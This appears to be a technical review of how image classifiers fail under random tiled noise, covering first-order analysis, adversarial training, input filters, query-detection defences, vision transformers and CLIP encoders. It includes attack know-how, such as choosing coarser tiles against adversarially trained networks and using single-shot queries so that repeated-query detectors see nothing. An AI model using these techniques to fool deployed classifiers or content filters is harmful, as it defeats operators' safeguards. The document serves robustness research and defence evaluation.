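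The first-order formula handles stripes more easily because it works for any way of grouping pixels. If n pixels share a sign, the typical change in the loss is √n · c times that of pixel noise, where c is now the cosine between the gradient and its average over those groups. A tile has k² pixels, which gives kc as before. A stripe on a 299×299 picture has 299 pixels in each colour channel, so stripes do more damage than pixel noise if c exceeds 0.058. Stripes put all their energy into waves that vary only across the stripes, so this condition is equivalent to the gradient having more than 1/299 of its power in those waves.

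Gradients may well meet this condition, since photographs of buildings, furniture and trees contain many upright edges, but the stripe experiments didn't measure it. They did show that direction matters, because Square Attack needed fewer queries when it started from vertical stripes than from horizontal ones, although both contain equally high frequencies. Low frequency alone therefore doesn't explain the damage. Noise does the most damage when its energy is concentrated in waves the network is sensitive to, and using tiles is one way to concentrate it there.

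### Why InceptionV3 resists better

Meunier and colleagues suggested that InceptionV3 resists tiled noise because its blocks apply filters of several sizes side by side. If a tile size mainly disturbs filters of one size, the others could still provide reliable information. They didn't test this explanation by changing the filters.

The proposed mechanism should mostly protect against patterns of a particular scale, but in Co and colleagues' tests, InceptionV3's labels also changed less often than those of ResNet50 and VGG19 under pixel noise. A cause that weakens all noise would fit that result better.

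Input scaling might be such a cause. Before the first layer, a network usually subtracts a constant from each pixel value and divides the result by another constant, called the standard deviation. PyTorch's InceptionV3 converts its input to the Inception scale, which uses a standard deviation of 0.5, while its ResNet50 and VGG16 use values of about 0.225. If the 2019 experiments used the library's standard settings, noise of 0.05 became 0.10 at InceptionV3's first layer and about 0.22 at the first layer of the other two networks.

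Kim and colleagues found that the choice of normalization constants matters for vision transformers. They ranked 1,174 trained networks by accuracy before and after adding Gaussian noise, which is independent for each pixel. Among eight versions of one transformer, the four with Inception constants all rose in the ranking under noise, and the other four all fell. Those four came from CLIP, a method that trains on pictures paired with captions, and used constants of about 0.27.

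Those networks also differed in their training, so the researchers fine-tuned the same starting weights on photographs of cats and dogs, using different constants. For one CLIP network, accuracy under noise was 54.0% with its original constants, 75.6% with Inception constants and 51.4% with the usual ImageNet constants. For a transformer trained on ordinary ImageNet labels, the corresponding figures differed little, at 88.2%, 89.2% and 87.9%.

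The theoretical explanation is that dividing pixel values by a smaller normalization constant makes the network more sensitive to changes in the pixels. If the rest of the network stays the same, the upper limit on this sensitivity is 1.91 times as high with CLIP's constants as with Inception's. But smaller constants enlarge the image's own contrasts by the same factor as the noise, and training can compensate by shrinking the first layer's weights. The fine-tuning results suggest that some networks don't fully compensate, but nobody has shown this for InceptionV3, a convolutional network with a different training history.

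Other results from the same study count against simple explanations based on architecture. Larger first-layer filters and smaller input images both made networks more resistant to Gaussian noise. This suggests ResNet50 should do better than InceptionV3, since its first-layer filters are 7 by 7 instead of 3 by 3 and it takes smaller images. However, these results are for noise that is independent at each pixel, and a tile gets wider in pixels as the image does.

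Frequency sensitivity doesn't explain InceptionV3's resistance either. Krishnamachari and colleagues found that its gradient is more concentrated at low frequencies than those of other standard networks, which should make tiling more effective against it relative to pixel noise. However, they measured how the gradient's power is distributed, not its total. A network with a small gradient could resist both kinds of noise even if tiles did much more damage than pixel noise. The input constants might make the gradient smaller, so they are a slightly better candidate explanation than mixed filter sizes, but differences in training and accuracy could matter just as much. The direct test would be to train InceptionV3 with each set of constants, then with a single filter size, and attack all the versions with the same tiled noise.

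### Why the best number of tiles is the same

Meunier and colleagues were surprised that the same number of tiles worked best at every noise budget and on all three networks. The first-order calculation explains why the noise budget made no difference. The gain from tiling, kc, doesn't depend on ε, so the same tile width maximises it for faint and strong noise. This should hold until the noise is strong enough to change the gradient substantially.

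The calculation predicts that different networks will share a best number only if their gradients vary on a similar scale relative to the whole picture. Such a similarity makes sense if the scale comes mainly from the photographs, where objects and their parts take up about the same share of the frame whether the picture is 224 or 299 pixels wide. In support of this idea, Krishnamachari and colleagues found similar frequency sensitivity across popular convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, though InceptionV3 was something of an exception, and quite different patterns for networks trained on other datasets.

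Filter size does not correctly predict the best number of tiles. Filters have a fixed size in pixels, so if they determined the best tile width, it would also be fixed in pixels, and the best number of tiles would be a third higher for InceptionV3 than for a 224-pixel network with the same filters. The best number would also differ between ResNet50, which starts with 7 by 7 filters, and VGG16, which starts with 3 by 3 filters. InceptionV3's mixed filter sizes would, if anything, make its best number different or less pronounced. Input constants don't affect these comparisons because they scale the effect of every tile size equally.

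The shared number counts more strongly against filters if the experiment located it precisely. But the curves have no error bars, and a difference of a third would be easy to miss if success rates are nearly flat around the peak. Calculating kc for each network at a range of tile widths would be a sharper test, and it requires only the gradients of a few thousand pictures. If kc peaked at a different number of tiles from the one that fools the network most often, the first-order explanation would be wrong or at least incomplete.

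## Robust training, input filtering and newer architectures

Adversarial training, which trains a network on pictures altered to fool it, is the best-tested defence against small perturbations. It should also protect against tiled noise, and tests with similar random patterns suggest that it does, at least on small pictures. Input filters and defences against repeated queries are much less useful against tiled noise.

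### How adversarial training works

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights θ to reduce the average loss on the training pictures. Adversarial training instead reduces the loss under the worst perturbation within the noise budget:

minimise over θ the average of max L(f_θ(x + τ), y), with every |τ_i| ≤ ε.

Nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a large network, so programs approximate it:

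1. Take a batch of training pictures.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run a few steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) to find a damaging perturbation for each picture.
3. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed pictures.
4. Repeat with the next batch.

With ten PGD steps, each weight update takes about eleven gradient computations instead of one. Meunier and colleagues cited this extra computation as their reason for testing a defended network only on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes.

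The worst case covers all perturbations within the budget, including tiled noise. If none of them can fool the network on an image, random tiles can't either, so the single-shot success rate is never higher than the worst-case rate.

This guarantee covers only perturbations within the chosen limit, so a network that resists every perturbation up to 0.03 may still fail at 0.05. Some researchers limit the perturbation's Euclidean length instead of the change to each pixel value. Krishnamachari and colleagues, for example, studied ImageNet networks trained with a length limit of 3, whereas tiled noise with ε = 0.05 on a 224 × 224-pixel image has a length of about 19.

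### The defended network from 2019

Meunier and colleagues trained a WideResNet, a residual network with unusually wide layers, on ten-step PGD perturbations. They then attacked it on 1,000 images, with the same perturbation limit as in training (ε = 0.03125) and up to 20,000 queries per image. PGD with 20 steps succeeded on 36% of the images, and the Parsimonious attack succeeded on 42%.

| Search method | Tiles per side | Success rate | Median queries |
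|---|---|---|---|
| Cauchy (1+1) | 10 | 29.5% | 60 |
| Cauchy (1+1) | 20 | 30.5% | 93 |
| Cauchy (1+1) | 32 | 31.7% | 764 |
| Diagonal CMA-ES | 10 | 30.5% | 85 |
| Diagonal CMA-ES | 20 | 31.3% | 151 |
| Diagonal CMA-ES | 32 | 34.7% | 860 |
| CMA-ES | 10 | 30.4% | 156 |
| CMA-ES | 20 | 40.2% | 740 |
| CMA-ES | 32 | 40.2% | 1,191 |

Two attacks without gradients beat PGD, so 36% understates how vulnerable the network was. The worst-case rate must be at least 42%.

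Finer grids, down to single-pixel tiles at 32 per side, never lowered the success rate but made the searches much slower. Coarse tiles evidently help an attacker find easy successes quickly but rule out some perturbations that work on harder images.

The paper gives no single-shot rate for this network, but its searches provide a rough upper limit. With 10 tiles per side, the Cauchy search succeeded on 29.5% of pictures, and half of those successes came within 60 queries. The first 60 queries together therefore fooled the network on only about 15% of pictures, and a single draw from that search can't have done better. The search's draws were a little weaker than full tiled noise, so the limit for tiled noise could be somewhat higher.

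### Other random patterns on defended networks

Yan, Deng and colleagues came closer to a single-shot test in *On Procedural Adversarial Noise Attack And Defense* (2021). They added patterns from computer graphics, including Simplex and Worley noise, to pictures without queries or gradients, using a perturbation budget of 0.0465. Simplex noise is a relative of Perlin noise built on a grid of triangles. Worley noise scatters points over the picture and shades each pixel by its distance from the nearest point, producing a pattern of cells. The table gives accuracy under each kind of noise.

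| Network or defence | Gaussian | Perlin | Simplex (2D) | Worley (100 points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: ordinary ResNet-56 | 91.8% | 63.3% | 50.5% | 51.6% |
| CIFAR-10: PGD adversarial training | 87.2% | 85.5% | 85.5% | 86.0% |
| ImageNet: ordinary InceptionV3 | 78.0% | 53.4% | 72.9% | 32.3% |
| ImageNet: ensemble adversarial training | 74.1% | 64.7% | 70.6% | 55.9% |
| ImageNet: feature denoising | 64.2% | 63.4% | 63.2% | 63.3% |
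| ImageNet: JPEG compression | 77.1% | 55.5% | 71.4% | 34.4% |
| ImageNet: random resizing and padding | 75.1% | 52.0% | 69.4% | 31.9% |

Gaussian noise lowered the accuracy of most of these networks only slightly, so its column approximates accuracy without an attack. Compared with that baseline, Simplex noise reduced the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's correct answers by about 45% and the adversarially trained network's by about 2%.

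The Simplex grid on CIFAR-10 had a spacing of 4 pixels, or eight cells across the picture, which is close to 10 tiles per side. But tiled noise uses the full budget everywhere, while smooth noise reaches it only in places, so random tiles would probably succeed on more than 2% of pictures.

On ImageNet, the protection reduced accuracy on clean images more. The feature-denoising network, which has extra layers that smooth its internal values, lost only about one point of accuracy under any of the patterns, but its accuracy on clean images was about 14 points lower than the ordinary network's. An operator who expects mostly clean images might not accept that.

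In the same paper's attack experiments, InceptionV3's error rate on ImageNet was 49% with the 2D Simplex pattern, compared with 27% in the table above. The two experiments used different software and different copies of the network, so comparisons between them are unreliable.

Co and colleagues tested ensemble adversarial training against more patterns. This method trains a network on perturbations made against several other networks, so that it learns to resist more than attacks on itself. They compared two versions of Inception-ResNet-v2, both with a 20.1% error rate on clean pictures. One strong Perlin pattern raised the error to 58.2% on the ordinary version and 45.9% on the defended one. These increases equal about 48% and 32% of the pictures that each version initially classified correctly.

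The defense helped less when an attacker could try many patterns. At least one of 1,000 Perlin patterns fooled the ordinary classifier on about 84% of the pictures it had classified correctly, and the defended classifier on about 74%. Co and colleagues concluded that training on gradient-based attacks doesn't cover enough of the possible perturbations.

A newer defence was also less effective against Square Attack, which searches using squares, than against a gradient attack. In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) added random noise to the internal values of small networks that classify pictures of clothing, and shaped the noise to match the way an attack disturbs those values. Under a strong gradient attack, accuracy was 55% with shaped noise, 24% with unshaped noise and 0% with none. Shaping the noise helped much less against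 Square Attack, and only at the largest budgets.

### What adversarial training may do to the best tile size

The Perlin pattern in that comparison may make the defended network look more robust than it is. It was the strongest pattern against the ordinary InceptionV3, and the strongest patterns against ordinary networks had narrow, closely spaced bands. The defended network was weaker against wide bands. Its error rate under Gabor noise had a correlation of 0.90 with band width, the highest of any network tested. Co and colleagues suggest that gradient attacks mostly produce fine patterns, so a network trained on them learns to resist fine patterns in particular.

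Krishnamachari and colleagues found a similar shift by measuring input gradients. Adversarially trained networks were most sensitive to low frequencies on all three datasets tested, whereas ordinary ImageNet networks were most sensitive to middle frequencies. Results on altered pictures were consistent with this. On a 25-class subset of ImageNet, an adversarially trained ResNet50 was nearly as accurate as an ordinary one on clean pictures (81.8% against 84.6%), but simulated fog, which changes brightness over broad areas, reduced its accuracy to 13.7%, against 44.6% for the ordinary network. Fog isn't limited by a noise budget, so this result indicates where the network is weak but not how it would perform against faint noise.

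Adversarial training has two opposing effects on tiled noise. To first order, the typical change in the loss is εkc‖g‖, where k is the tile width, c measures how much of the gradient remains after averaging over tiles, and ‖g‖ is the gradient's length. The shift toward low frequencies raises c, especially for wide tiles. But adversarial training also shrinks the gradient, because the worst perturbation raises the loss, to first order, by ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values, and training against it penalises that sum.

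As an invented example, suppose c is 0.5 for tiles 6 pixels wide and 0.08 for tiles 30 pixels wide on an ordinary network, which makes kc 3 and 2.4. Adversarial training raises c to 0.9 and 0.5 but cuts the gradient to a tenth of its length. Damage relative to pixel noise on the ordinary network therefore falls to 0.54 for the small tiles and 1.5 for the large ones. The large tiles now do more harm than the small ones.

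An attacker facing such a network should therefore try fewer, larger tiles than the 30 or 50 per side that the 2019 searches used on ImageNet. A defender who tests only those grid sizes could overestimate the network's resistance. The quick successes with 10 tiles per side on CIFAR-10 fit this prediction, but a coarse grid also speeds up a search because it leaves fewer values to choose.

### Filtering the noise out

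A median filter replaces each pixel value with the middle value among its neighbours, which removes isolated specks well and keeps edges fairly sharp. Co and colleagues retrained InceptionV3 with a median filter in front of it and tested perturbation budgets from 4 to 16 grey levels. The filter lowered the typical error rate by 7.2 to 10.8 percentage points under Gabor noise and by 13.2 to 16.9 points under Perlin noise. They suspect that much of the noise survived because it swings between its highest and lowest allowed values.

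A small median filter should do even less against tiles. If all nine pixels in a 3 by 3 window shift by +ε, their median also shifts by +ε, so the filter leaves the noise inside a tile unchanged. On a flat background, straight borders between tiles also survive, because at least six of the nine pixels are on the centre pixel's side. The noise can change sign only at a tile's corner pixels, and only where the other three tiles meeting at that corner all have the opposite sign, which has a probability of one in eight. With tiles 6 pixels wide, this affects about 1.4% of the pixels.

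On the same flat background, the median filter leaves even pixel noise at full strength. The median of nine values that are each +ε or −ε is whichever of the two is more common. Because neighbouring windows overlap, neighbouring pixels tend to share a sign after filtering, so the noise forms clumps and becomes more like tiled noise. Texture in real pictures complicates this, but a median filter could still be a poor defence against ±ε noise.

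Yan and colleagues found that median, Gaussian and bilateral filters had no useful effect on ImageNet. (A bilateral filter averages neighbouring pixels but gives more weight to those of similar brightness.) On CIFAR-10, a bilateral filter kept VGG19's accuracy at about 86% under Simplex and Worley noise. They attribute the difference to the number of classes. Another possible cause is that their ImageNet networks were ready-made and had not been trained on filtered images, whereas Co and colleagues retrained theirs.

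In the earlier table, JPEG compression and random resizing barely helped InceptionV3 and sometimes hurt it. This makes sense for broad patterns, because compression mostly discards fine detail and resizing keeps large blocks intact.

A filter designed for tiles might work better. Tiled noise jumps by 2ε along straight, evenly spaced lines, a pattern that is rare in photographs. Given the grid, the filter could compare the pixels on either side of each border, estimate which tiles have opposite signs, and subtract the noise. The attacker could then shift the grid or vary its spacing, so this would probably protect only against the simplest version of the attack.

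### Defences against repeated queries

Some defences leave the network alone and change the scores it returns. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* describes one that works in three steps:

1. Compute the direction in which the picture would have to change to shrink the gap between the top two probabilities.
2. Alter the returned probabilities, by at most 0.5 in total, so that an attacker who compares scores infers a different direction.
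3. Check that the top label is still the same, and restore it if it isn't.

The paper proves that a search attacker who takes small random steps misjudges at least a fraction θ/180 of them, apart from a correction that shrinks as the steps get smaller. Here θ is the angle in degrees between the true direction and the direction inferred from the scores. Many of the angles measured on ImageNet were near 50 degrees, so at least about 28% of the attacker's decisions would be wrong, and these errors add up over hundreds of queries.

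A single-shot attack involves no such decisions. The defence never changes the top label, so every random pattern that fools the undefended network also fools the defended one.

The results on CIFAR-10 indirectly show that the defence stopped most of the long searches but not the attacks that succeeded early by chance. Without the defence, Square Attack fooled a ResNet-18 on 99.4% of images and needed 112 queries on average. With it, the success rate fell to 30.7% and successful attacks averaged 11 queries, so at least half of them must have taken 22 queries or fewer.

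Operators who store recent queries and look for long runs of nearly identical images would find none, because the attacker submits each image only once.

### Vision transformers

The gradient-confusion experiments also suggest that random stripes alone fool ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that splits a 224-pixel picture into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, on at most about a third of pictures. Square Attack with ε = 0.05 succeeded on 97.9% of pictures without the defence and on 33.8% with it. If the test used the attack's standard opening, the first query added only random vertical stripes, and the defence couldn't have changed its outcome. The 33.8% would then include every picture that the stripes alone fooled.

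An older defence called AAA, which also alters scores and did not reduce this network's accuracy, limited the attack's success rate to 26.7%, so the true figure may be even lower. The same opening works at least half the time on VGG16. ViT-B/16 looks more resistant to stripes than VGG16, but this is little evidence of how it compares with ResNet50.

Square tiles raise another question, because they can line up with a transformer's patches. With 14 tiles per side, every tile covers exactly one patch. The network's first step multiplies the 768 pixel values in a patch by learned weights, giving a list of numbers called a token. A constant shift in each colour channel then adds

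ε · (s_R w_R + s_G w_G + s_B w_B)

to the token, where each s is +1 or −1 and each w is the sum of the weights for that colour. Every token moves by one of only eight possible amounts. How much harm this does depends on how strongly the weights respond to a patch's average colour, as opposed to the detail within it.

Wider tiles move that average further, as the table below shows for grids that fit the patches evenly.

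| Tiles per side | Tile width | Tiles in each patch | Typical shift in a patch's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 (pixel noise) | 1 pixel | 256 | 0.06ε |
| 56 | 4 pixels | 16 | 0.25ε |
| 28 | 8 pixels | 4 | 0.5ε |
| 14 | 16 pixels | 1 | ε |

Aligned tiles shift the average 16 times as much as pixel noise does, which might make them a strong attack. But Krishnamachari and colleagues found that an ordinary vision transformer was sensitive mainly to middle and high frequencies, and a grid with 14 tiles per side puts most of its noise at low frequencies. Comparing grids with 14, 28, 30, 50 and 56 tiles per side would settle which effect matters more and whether alignment itself makes a difference, but none of the experiments described here included that comparison.

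### Gaussian noise and fooling images

Research on transformers more often uses Gaussian noise. Kim and colleagues reported that transformers with larger patches resist this noise better, judging by changes in accuracy ranking. Accuracy itself gives a different impression, as these three versions of one transformer show.

| Patch size | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy with noise | Accuracy lost, as a share |
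|---|---|---|---|
| 32 by 32 | 80.7% | 65.3% | 19.1% |
| 16 by 16 | 84.5% | 71.2% | 15.8% |
| 8 by 8 | 85.8% | 73.5% | 14.3% |

The network with the largest patches lost the most accuracy. In six of seven pairs of transformers that differ only in patch size (16 or 32 pixels), the one with smaller patches kept a larger share of its accuracy. A network near the bottom of the ranking can climb many places simply because others lose more accuracy in absolute terms. The benefit of smaller input images is better supported. One transformer's accuracy fell from 79.2% to 62.2% with 224-pixel inputs, and from 81.1% to 60.2% with 384-pixel inputs.

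Even if large patches do help, they might not help against tiled noise, because averaging over a patch can't cancel a shift that all its pixels share.

Fooling images are meaningless pictures that a network labels with high confidence. Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, started from a black picture, changed one randomly chosen pixel value at a time, and kept each change that raised the network's confidence in a chosen label. With 50,000 queries per label, they fooled ViT-B/16 for all 1,000 classes and ResNet-50 for 96% of them. A shorter test used an older method that starts from random pixels. With about 8,000 queries per label, its median confidence reached 95% on ViT-B/16 but only 29% on ResNet-50.

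The results from Gupta and colleagues don't establish that ViT-B/16 is also easier to fool with tiled noise, because they put no limit on the change to a pixel and used feedback from thousands of queries. Their pictures also contained no real object, so the noise didn't have to overcome any evidence for a correct label.

### CLIP and multimodal models

CLIP trains an image encoder and a text encoder together, so that they produce similar lists of numbers for a picture and its caption. To classify a picture, a program compares it with a short description of each class and picks the closest match. Kim and colleagues attributed CLIP's weakness against Gaussian noise to its input constants. If they are right, CLIP should also be more vulnerable to tiled noise, because those constants enlarge every kind of noise equally.

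Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, tested CLIP under optimised attacks. The model had to choose which of two pictures was more like a third, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. One CLIP encoder scored 85.1% on unaltered pictures and 0% when an attack changed the third picture by at most 4 grey levels. After adversarial training on ImageNet, the same encoder scored 79.1% under attack and, unusually for such a defence, improved to 91.0% on unaltered pictures.

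These results describe nearly the worst perturbation at a budget of 0.016. The defended encoder should therefore keep at least roughly 79% accuracy against random tiles at that budget, but this may not hold at 0.05. The undefended encoder's score of 0% does not mean that random noise would harm it much, since optimised attacks also defeat ordinary networks that pixel noise barely affects.

One of the training methods Croce and colleagues used could also protect multimodal models, which answer questions about pictures in words. It trains the encoder to give a perturbed picture nearly the same list of numbers that the original encoder gave the clean one:

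minimise the average of max ‖φ_original(x) − φ(x + τ)‖².

Here φ_original is the encoder before this training and φ is the new one. Because the new encoder's output for clean pictures stays close to the original's, a developer can swap it into an existing multimodal model without retraining the language part. Whether random tiles change such a model's answers would depend on the question as well as the encoder. A shift from "laptop" to "notebook computer" might not affect the answer, but one that blurs the difference between two similar road signs could.

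## Whether failure under random tiled noise shows a lack of robustness

Meunier and colleagues concluded that convolutional networks "are not robust to tiled random noise". They don't spell out the reasoning, but it needs three premises:

1. The noise leaves the correct label unchanged, so a person would still give the same answer.
2. One random draw often changes the network's answer.
3. A robust classifier would keep its answer.

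There is good evidence that networks change their answers, but the evidence about people is indirect because nobody seems to have tested them on these pictures. Whether the last premise is true depends on what "robust" means.

### What people would see

Researchers limit the noise partly so that the correct label stays the same. Co and colleagues describe their limit as a proxy for this condition, but admit that coarse patterns tend to be more visible than fine ones of the same magnitude. Tiled noise is therefore probably easier to see than pixel noise with the same ε.

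The argument only needs people to recognise the object, though, and they can often do that through a visible pattern. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest human experiment, which laid a 14 by 14 grid over each picture and made its cells lighter or darker in a checkerboard pattern. Nineteen students looked at each picture for 2.5 seconds and then chose one of 16 categories, such as dog, boat or chair. They averaged 53.1% accuracy, and the best observer reached 63.4%.

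Those scores are low, but the pattern was much stronger than the 2019 noise. The weakest of its five strengths shifted brightness by 50 grey levels, about four times the shift of 13 at ε = 0.05, and the strongest shifted it by at least 150. The averages cover all five strengths, so they are a poor guide to how well people would cope with a shift of 13.

In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023), Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues tested which frequencies of noise interfere with recognition in 14 people and 76 networks. They added noise from one narrow frequency band at a time to grey, low-contrast ImageNet pictures. The noise reduced people's accuracy mainly within a single octave (a doubling of frequency), roughly 28 to 56 cycles per picture. The networks were sensitive to a range 2.3 to 6 octaves wide, so they also made more errors with noise at lower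 and higher frequencies that had little effect on people.

By a rough calculation, noise with 50 tiles per side has about a fifth of its energy between 28 and 56 cycles, and noise with 30 tiles per side has less than a tenth. Most of the rest is at lower frequencies. So people should see the tiles but still recognise the object, especially with the coarser grid.

Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017) directly compared people and networks on pixel noise in *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*. They showed five people noisy pictures for a fifth of a second each and gave three networks the same 16-category task. The last column below shows the fall in accuracy as a share of accuracy without noise.

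| Observer | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy with noise of width 0.1 | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80.5% | 75.1% | 7% |
| VGG-16 | 89.9% | 44.0% | 51% |
| GoogLeNet | 81.7% | 34.0% | 58% |
| AlexNet | 70.0% | 19.3% | 72% |

People lost some correct answers too, so it would be unfair to expect a network to lose none. A proper control for the 2019 result would measure how many correct answers people lose under tiled noise and subtract that from the network's loss. The control would need broad categories, since most people can't name ImageNet's dog breeds even in a clean picture.

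### Near-ties and confusable classes

Some of the network's changed answers are less serious than the success rate suggests. In Co and colleagues' example of a cat classified as a "shower curtain", the network's confidence in "tabby" falls from 70.6% to 15.7%, and "shower curtain" becomes the top label with only 23.6%. "Tiger cat" and "Egyptian cat" are also in the top five, and the three cat classes together have 35.4%. The attack succeeds by the usual measure, even though the network is still more confident in the cat classes combined than in "shower curtain".

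A top-5 measure, which accepts the correct label anywhere among the five highest scores, would count this attack as a failure. A system that ignored answers below 50% confidence would give no answer instead of reporting a shower curtain. That could be enough for an attacker trying to get a picture past a filter that blocks cats, unless the operator sends unclassified pictures to a person.

Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, examined the wrong labels that networks gave to 289,244 adversarial examples. They made these examples with gradient attacks on 19,025 pictures that all seven of their networks classified correctly, and the examples transferred between networks. In 71% of cases, the new label had been among the network's top five for the clean picture. About 85% of the altered dog pictures got the label of another canine. ImageNet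 has 130 canine classes, so a wrong label chosen at random would be another canine 13% of the time. Of the altered bird pictures, 71% got a label from the 59 bird classes.

Similarly, *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"* (2020) reports that the label after an attack generally resembles the original in both appearance and meaning, though occasionally the two have little in common except a visual pattern.

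Random tiled noise may behave differently from a gradient attack because it can't be directed toward the nearest wrong label. But switching to a similar label still takes the smallest change to the image, so many of the 2019 successes could well be swaps between similar breeds or objects.

Judging by the comparison with people, the errors can't all be confusions between similar classes. That comparison used only 16 broad categories, so mistaking one breed for another didn't count as an error, yet VGG-16 still lost half its correct answers under pixel noise. Under stronger noise (width 0.35), AlexNet answered "bottle" for 92% of pictures and VGG-16 answered "dog" for 63%, which similarity between classes can hardly explain.

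Near-ties, where the classifier's top two scores are close, are harder to rule out as an explanation. Noise changes the labels of some pictures much more easily than others, which suggests that the gap between the top two scores matters a lot. Researchers could sort pictures by that gap before adding tiled noise. If nearly all the failures came from pictures with a tiny gap, the noise would mostly be revealing uncertainty that was already there. That would be a milder fault than losing a confident answer, but still a fault if people find the same pictures easy.

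### Average-case and worst-case robustness

Two different questions can decide whether a classifier is robust. Average-case robustness concerns how often it survives a random change, and worst-case robustness concerns whether it survives every change within the noise budget. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, define both in terms of the error set E, which contains every input the classifier gets wrong:

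average-case robustness = P(x′ is not in E), for a randomly altered picture x′

worst-case robustness = P(d(x, E) > ε), for a clean picture x

where d(x, E) is the distance from x to the nearest error. For the present question, x′ is a picture with tiled noise, and the distance is the largest change to any pixel value.

A network that fails on average under random tiled noise also fails in the worst case, because any random pattern that fools it is a perturbation within the budget. VGG16's worst-case failure rate at ε = 0.05 must therefore be at least 29%, the lower limit on the single-shot attack's success rate against it.

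Withstanding random noise doesn't show that a classifier is robust. A typical draw of pixel noise at 0.063 fools InceptionV3 on only about 6% of pictures, but search attacks with the smaller budget of 0.05 fool it on more than 99%. Testing more random patterns doesn't help much. If 1,000 of them all fail on a picture, a tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of patterns would work. But an attacker needs only one that works, and because each pattern is set by 7,500 coin tosses, 0.3% of them is still an astronomical number.

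The 2019 result therefore shows that the three networks lack worst-case robustness, which earlier attacks had already established. Meunier and colleagues added new information about the average case by finding a simple kind of noise that does much more damage than researchers expected from random changes.

A classifier that fails under random tiled noise lacks robustness, even if it fails because training only on clean photographs didn't teach it to ignore tiles. Yin and colleagues give much the same explanation for poor robustness in general. Networks can reach 50% accuracy on ImageNet from fine detail that people can hardly see, and training rewards them for using it even though noise easily destroys it.

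A classifier can meet this standard. On the checkerboard pictures, a large vision transformer scored 98.6%, while people averaged 53.1% and a ResNet-50 scored 23.4%. Li and colleagues suggest that processing a picture in patches may help a transformer use the picture's light and dark regions separately. But the transformer had also trained on far more data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

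### From errors under noise to adversarial examples

Ford and colleagues argue that average-case and worst-case failures are much more closely linked than the definitions require. Their starting point is a classifier with a flat boundary between right and wrong answers. Suppose an experimenter adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, and the classifier errs on a fraction μ of the noisy copies. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and that part also has standard deviation σ. The Euclidean distance from the clean picture to the nearest error must then be

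d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve.

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is 0.23 away, because Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. The noise has a typical length of 5.54 on a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 values. An error rate of 1% under random noise therefore implies an adversarial example more than 20 times closer to the original picture than the noisy pictures are.

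Real networks don't have flat boundaries, but Ford and colleagues found that the formula's predictions were close for several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. In one case, Gaussian noise with a length of about 31 made an ImageNet network label a panda "miniature poodle" in 0.1% of draws. The formula predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and a gradient attack found one at 0.189.

The same reasoning gives a rough figure for tiled noise. Suppose one draw in ten at ε = 0.05 fools the network on some picture, the boundary is flat, and the effects of the 7,500 tile values are normally distributed. An attacker who chose every sign correctly could then succeed with noise about 54 times fainter, or roughly a quarter of a grey level, too faint for an ordinary image file to store.

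Ford and colleagues also use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which applies to boundaries of any shape. If Gaussian noise lands in the error set with probability μ (below one half), the median distance from a noisy picture to the nearest error is at most −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ). A flat boundary reaches this limit exactly, so no other shape gives a larger median distance at the same error rate. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) had proved a bound of this kind for a simple artificial dataset in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*. Ford and colleagues conclude that classifiers won't be robust in the worst case until they are "perfectly robust" to average-case corruptions.

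The theorem is sound but narrower than this conclusion might suggest. It concerns errors near noisy pictures, and extending it to clean ones relies on the boundary being nearly flat. Ford and colleagues report an exception in which an adversarially trained network for handwritten digits resisted small perturbations better than an ordinary one but did no better under noise. They also assume that noise never changes the correct label, which is the first premise of the argument about tiles.

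Other evidence counts against the broader suggestion that the two kinds of robustness improve together. In their own tests, adversarial training helped a CIFAR-10 network with noise and blur, but its accuracy under the most severe contrast change was 55.3%, compared with 85.7% for the ordinary network. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) tested five adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 and found that stronger adversarial training made the network more vulnerable to random degradations. Rotating the image by 90 degrees cut accuracy by 50%. In the frequency experiments of Subramanian and colleagues, adversarial training widened the range of noise that harmed the network, taking it further from the human range.

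Many of these changes are far larger than the budgets used in adversarial training, so they don't contradict the geometry. But a claim that a network is "robust to random changes" needs to specify which changes, because a network could pass a test with Gaussian noise and fail one with tiles.

Random noise is still a useful first check on a defence. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that other researchers had already broken, and none improved accuracy under Gaussian noise. Tiled noise could serve the same purpose and would take very little compute. If a defence doesn't help against random tiles, it hasn't made the network robust. Defences that pass this check still need to be tested against an optimised attack.

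### Whether a blind draw is an attack

Meunier and colleagues call their random pattern an attack, but it resembles what other researchers call image corruption. The pattern is not tailored to the image or the network, and a benchmark could include it alongside blur and fog. Li and colleagues treat their checkerboard this way, as one of six "distortions". On this view, the random pattern is not adversarial because it does not adapt to its target.

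The argument for calling this failure a lack of robustness is that someone could use the pattern to attack a classifier. Yin and colleagues describe the strongest of their single-wave patterns as "single query" black-box attacks. Co and colleagues see their random textures as a possible "large-scale indiscriminate attack" and as a standard test for machine-learning services. They add that the most dangerous attacks need the fewest queries and resources, and tiled noise needs very few of either.

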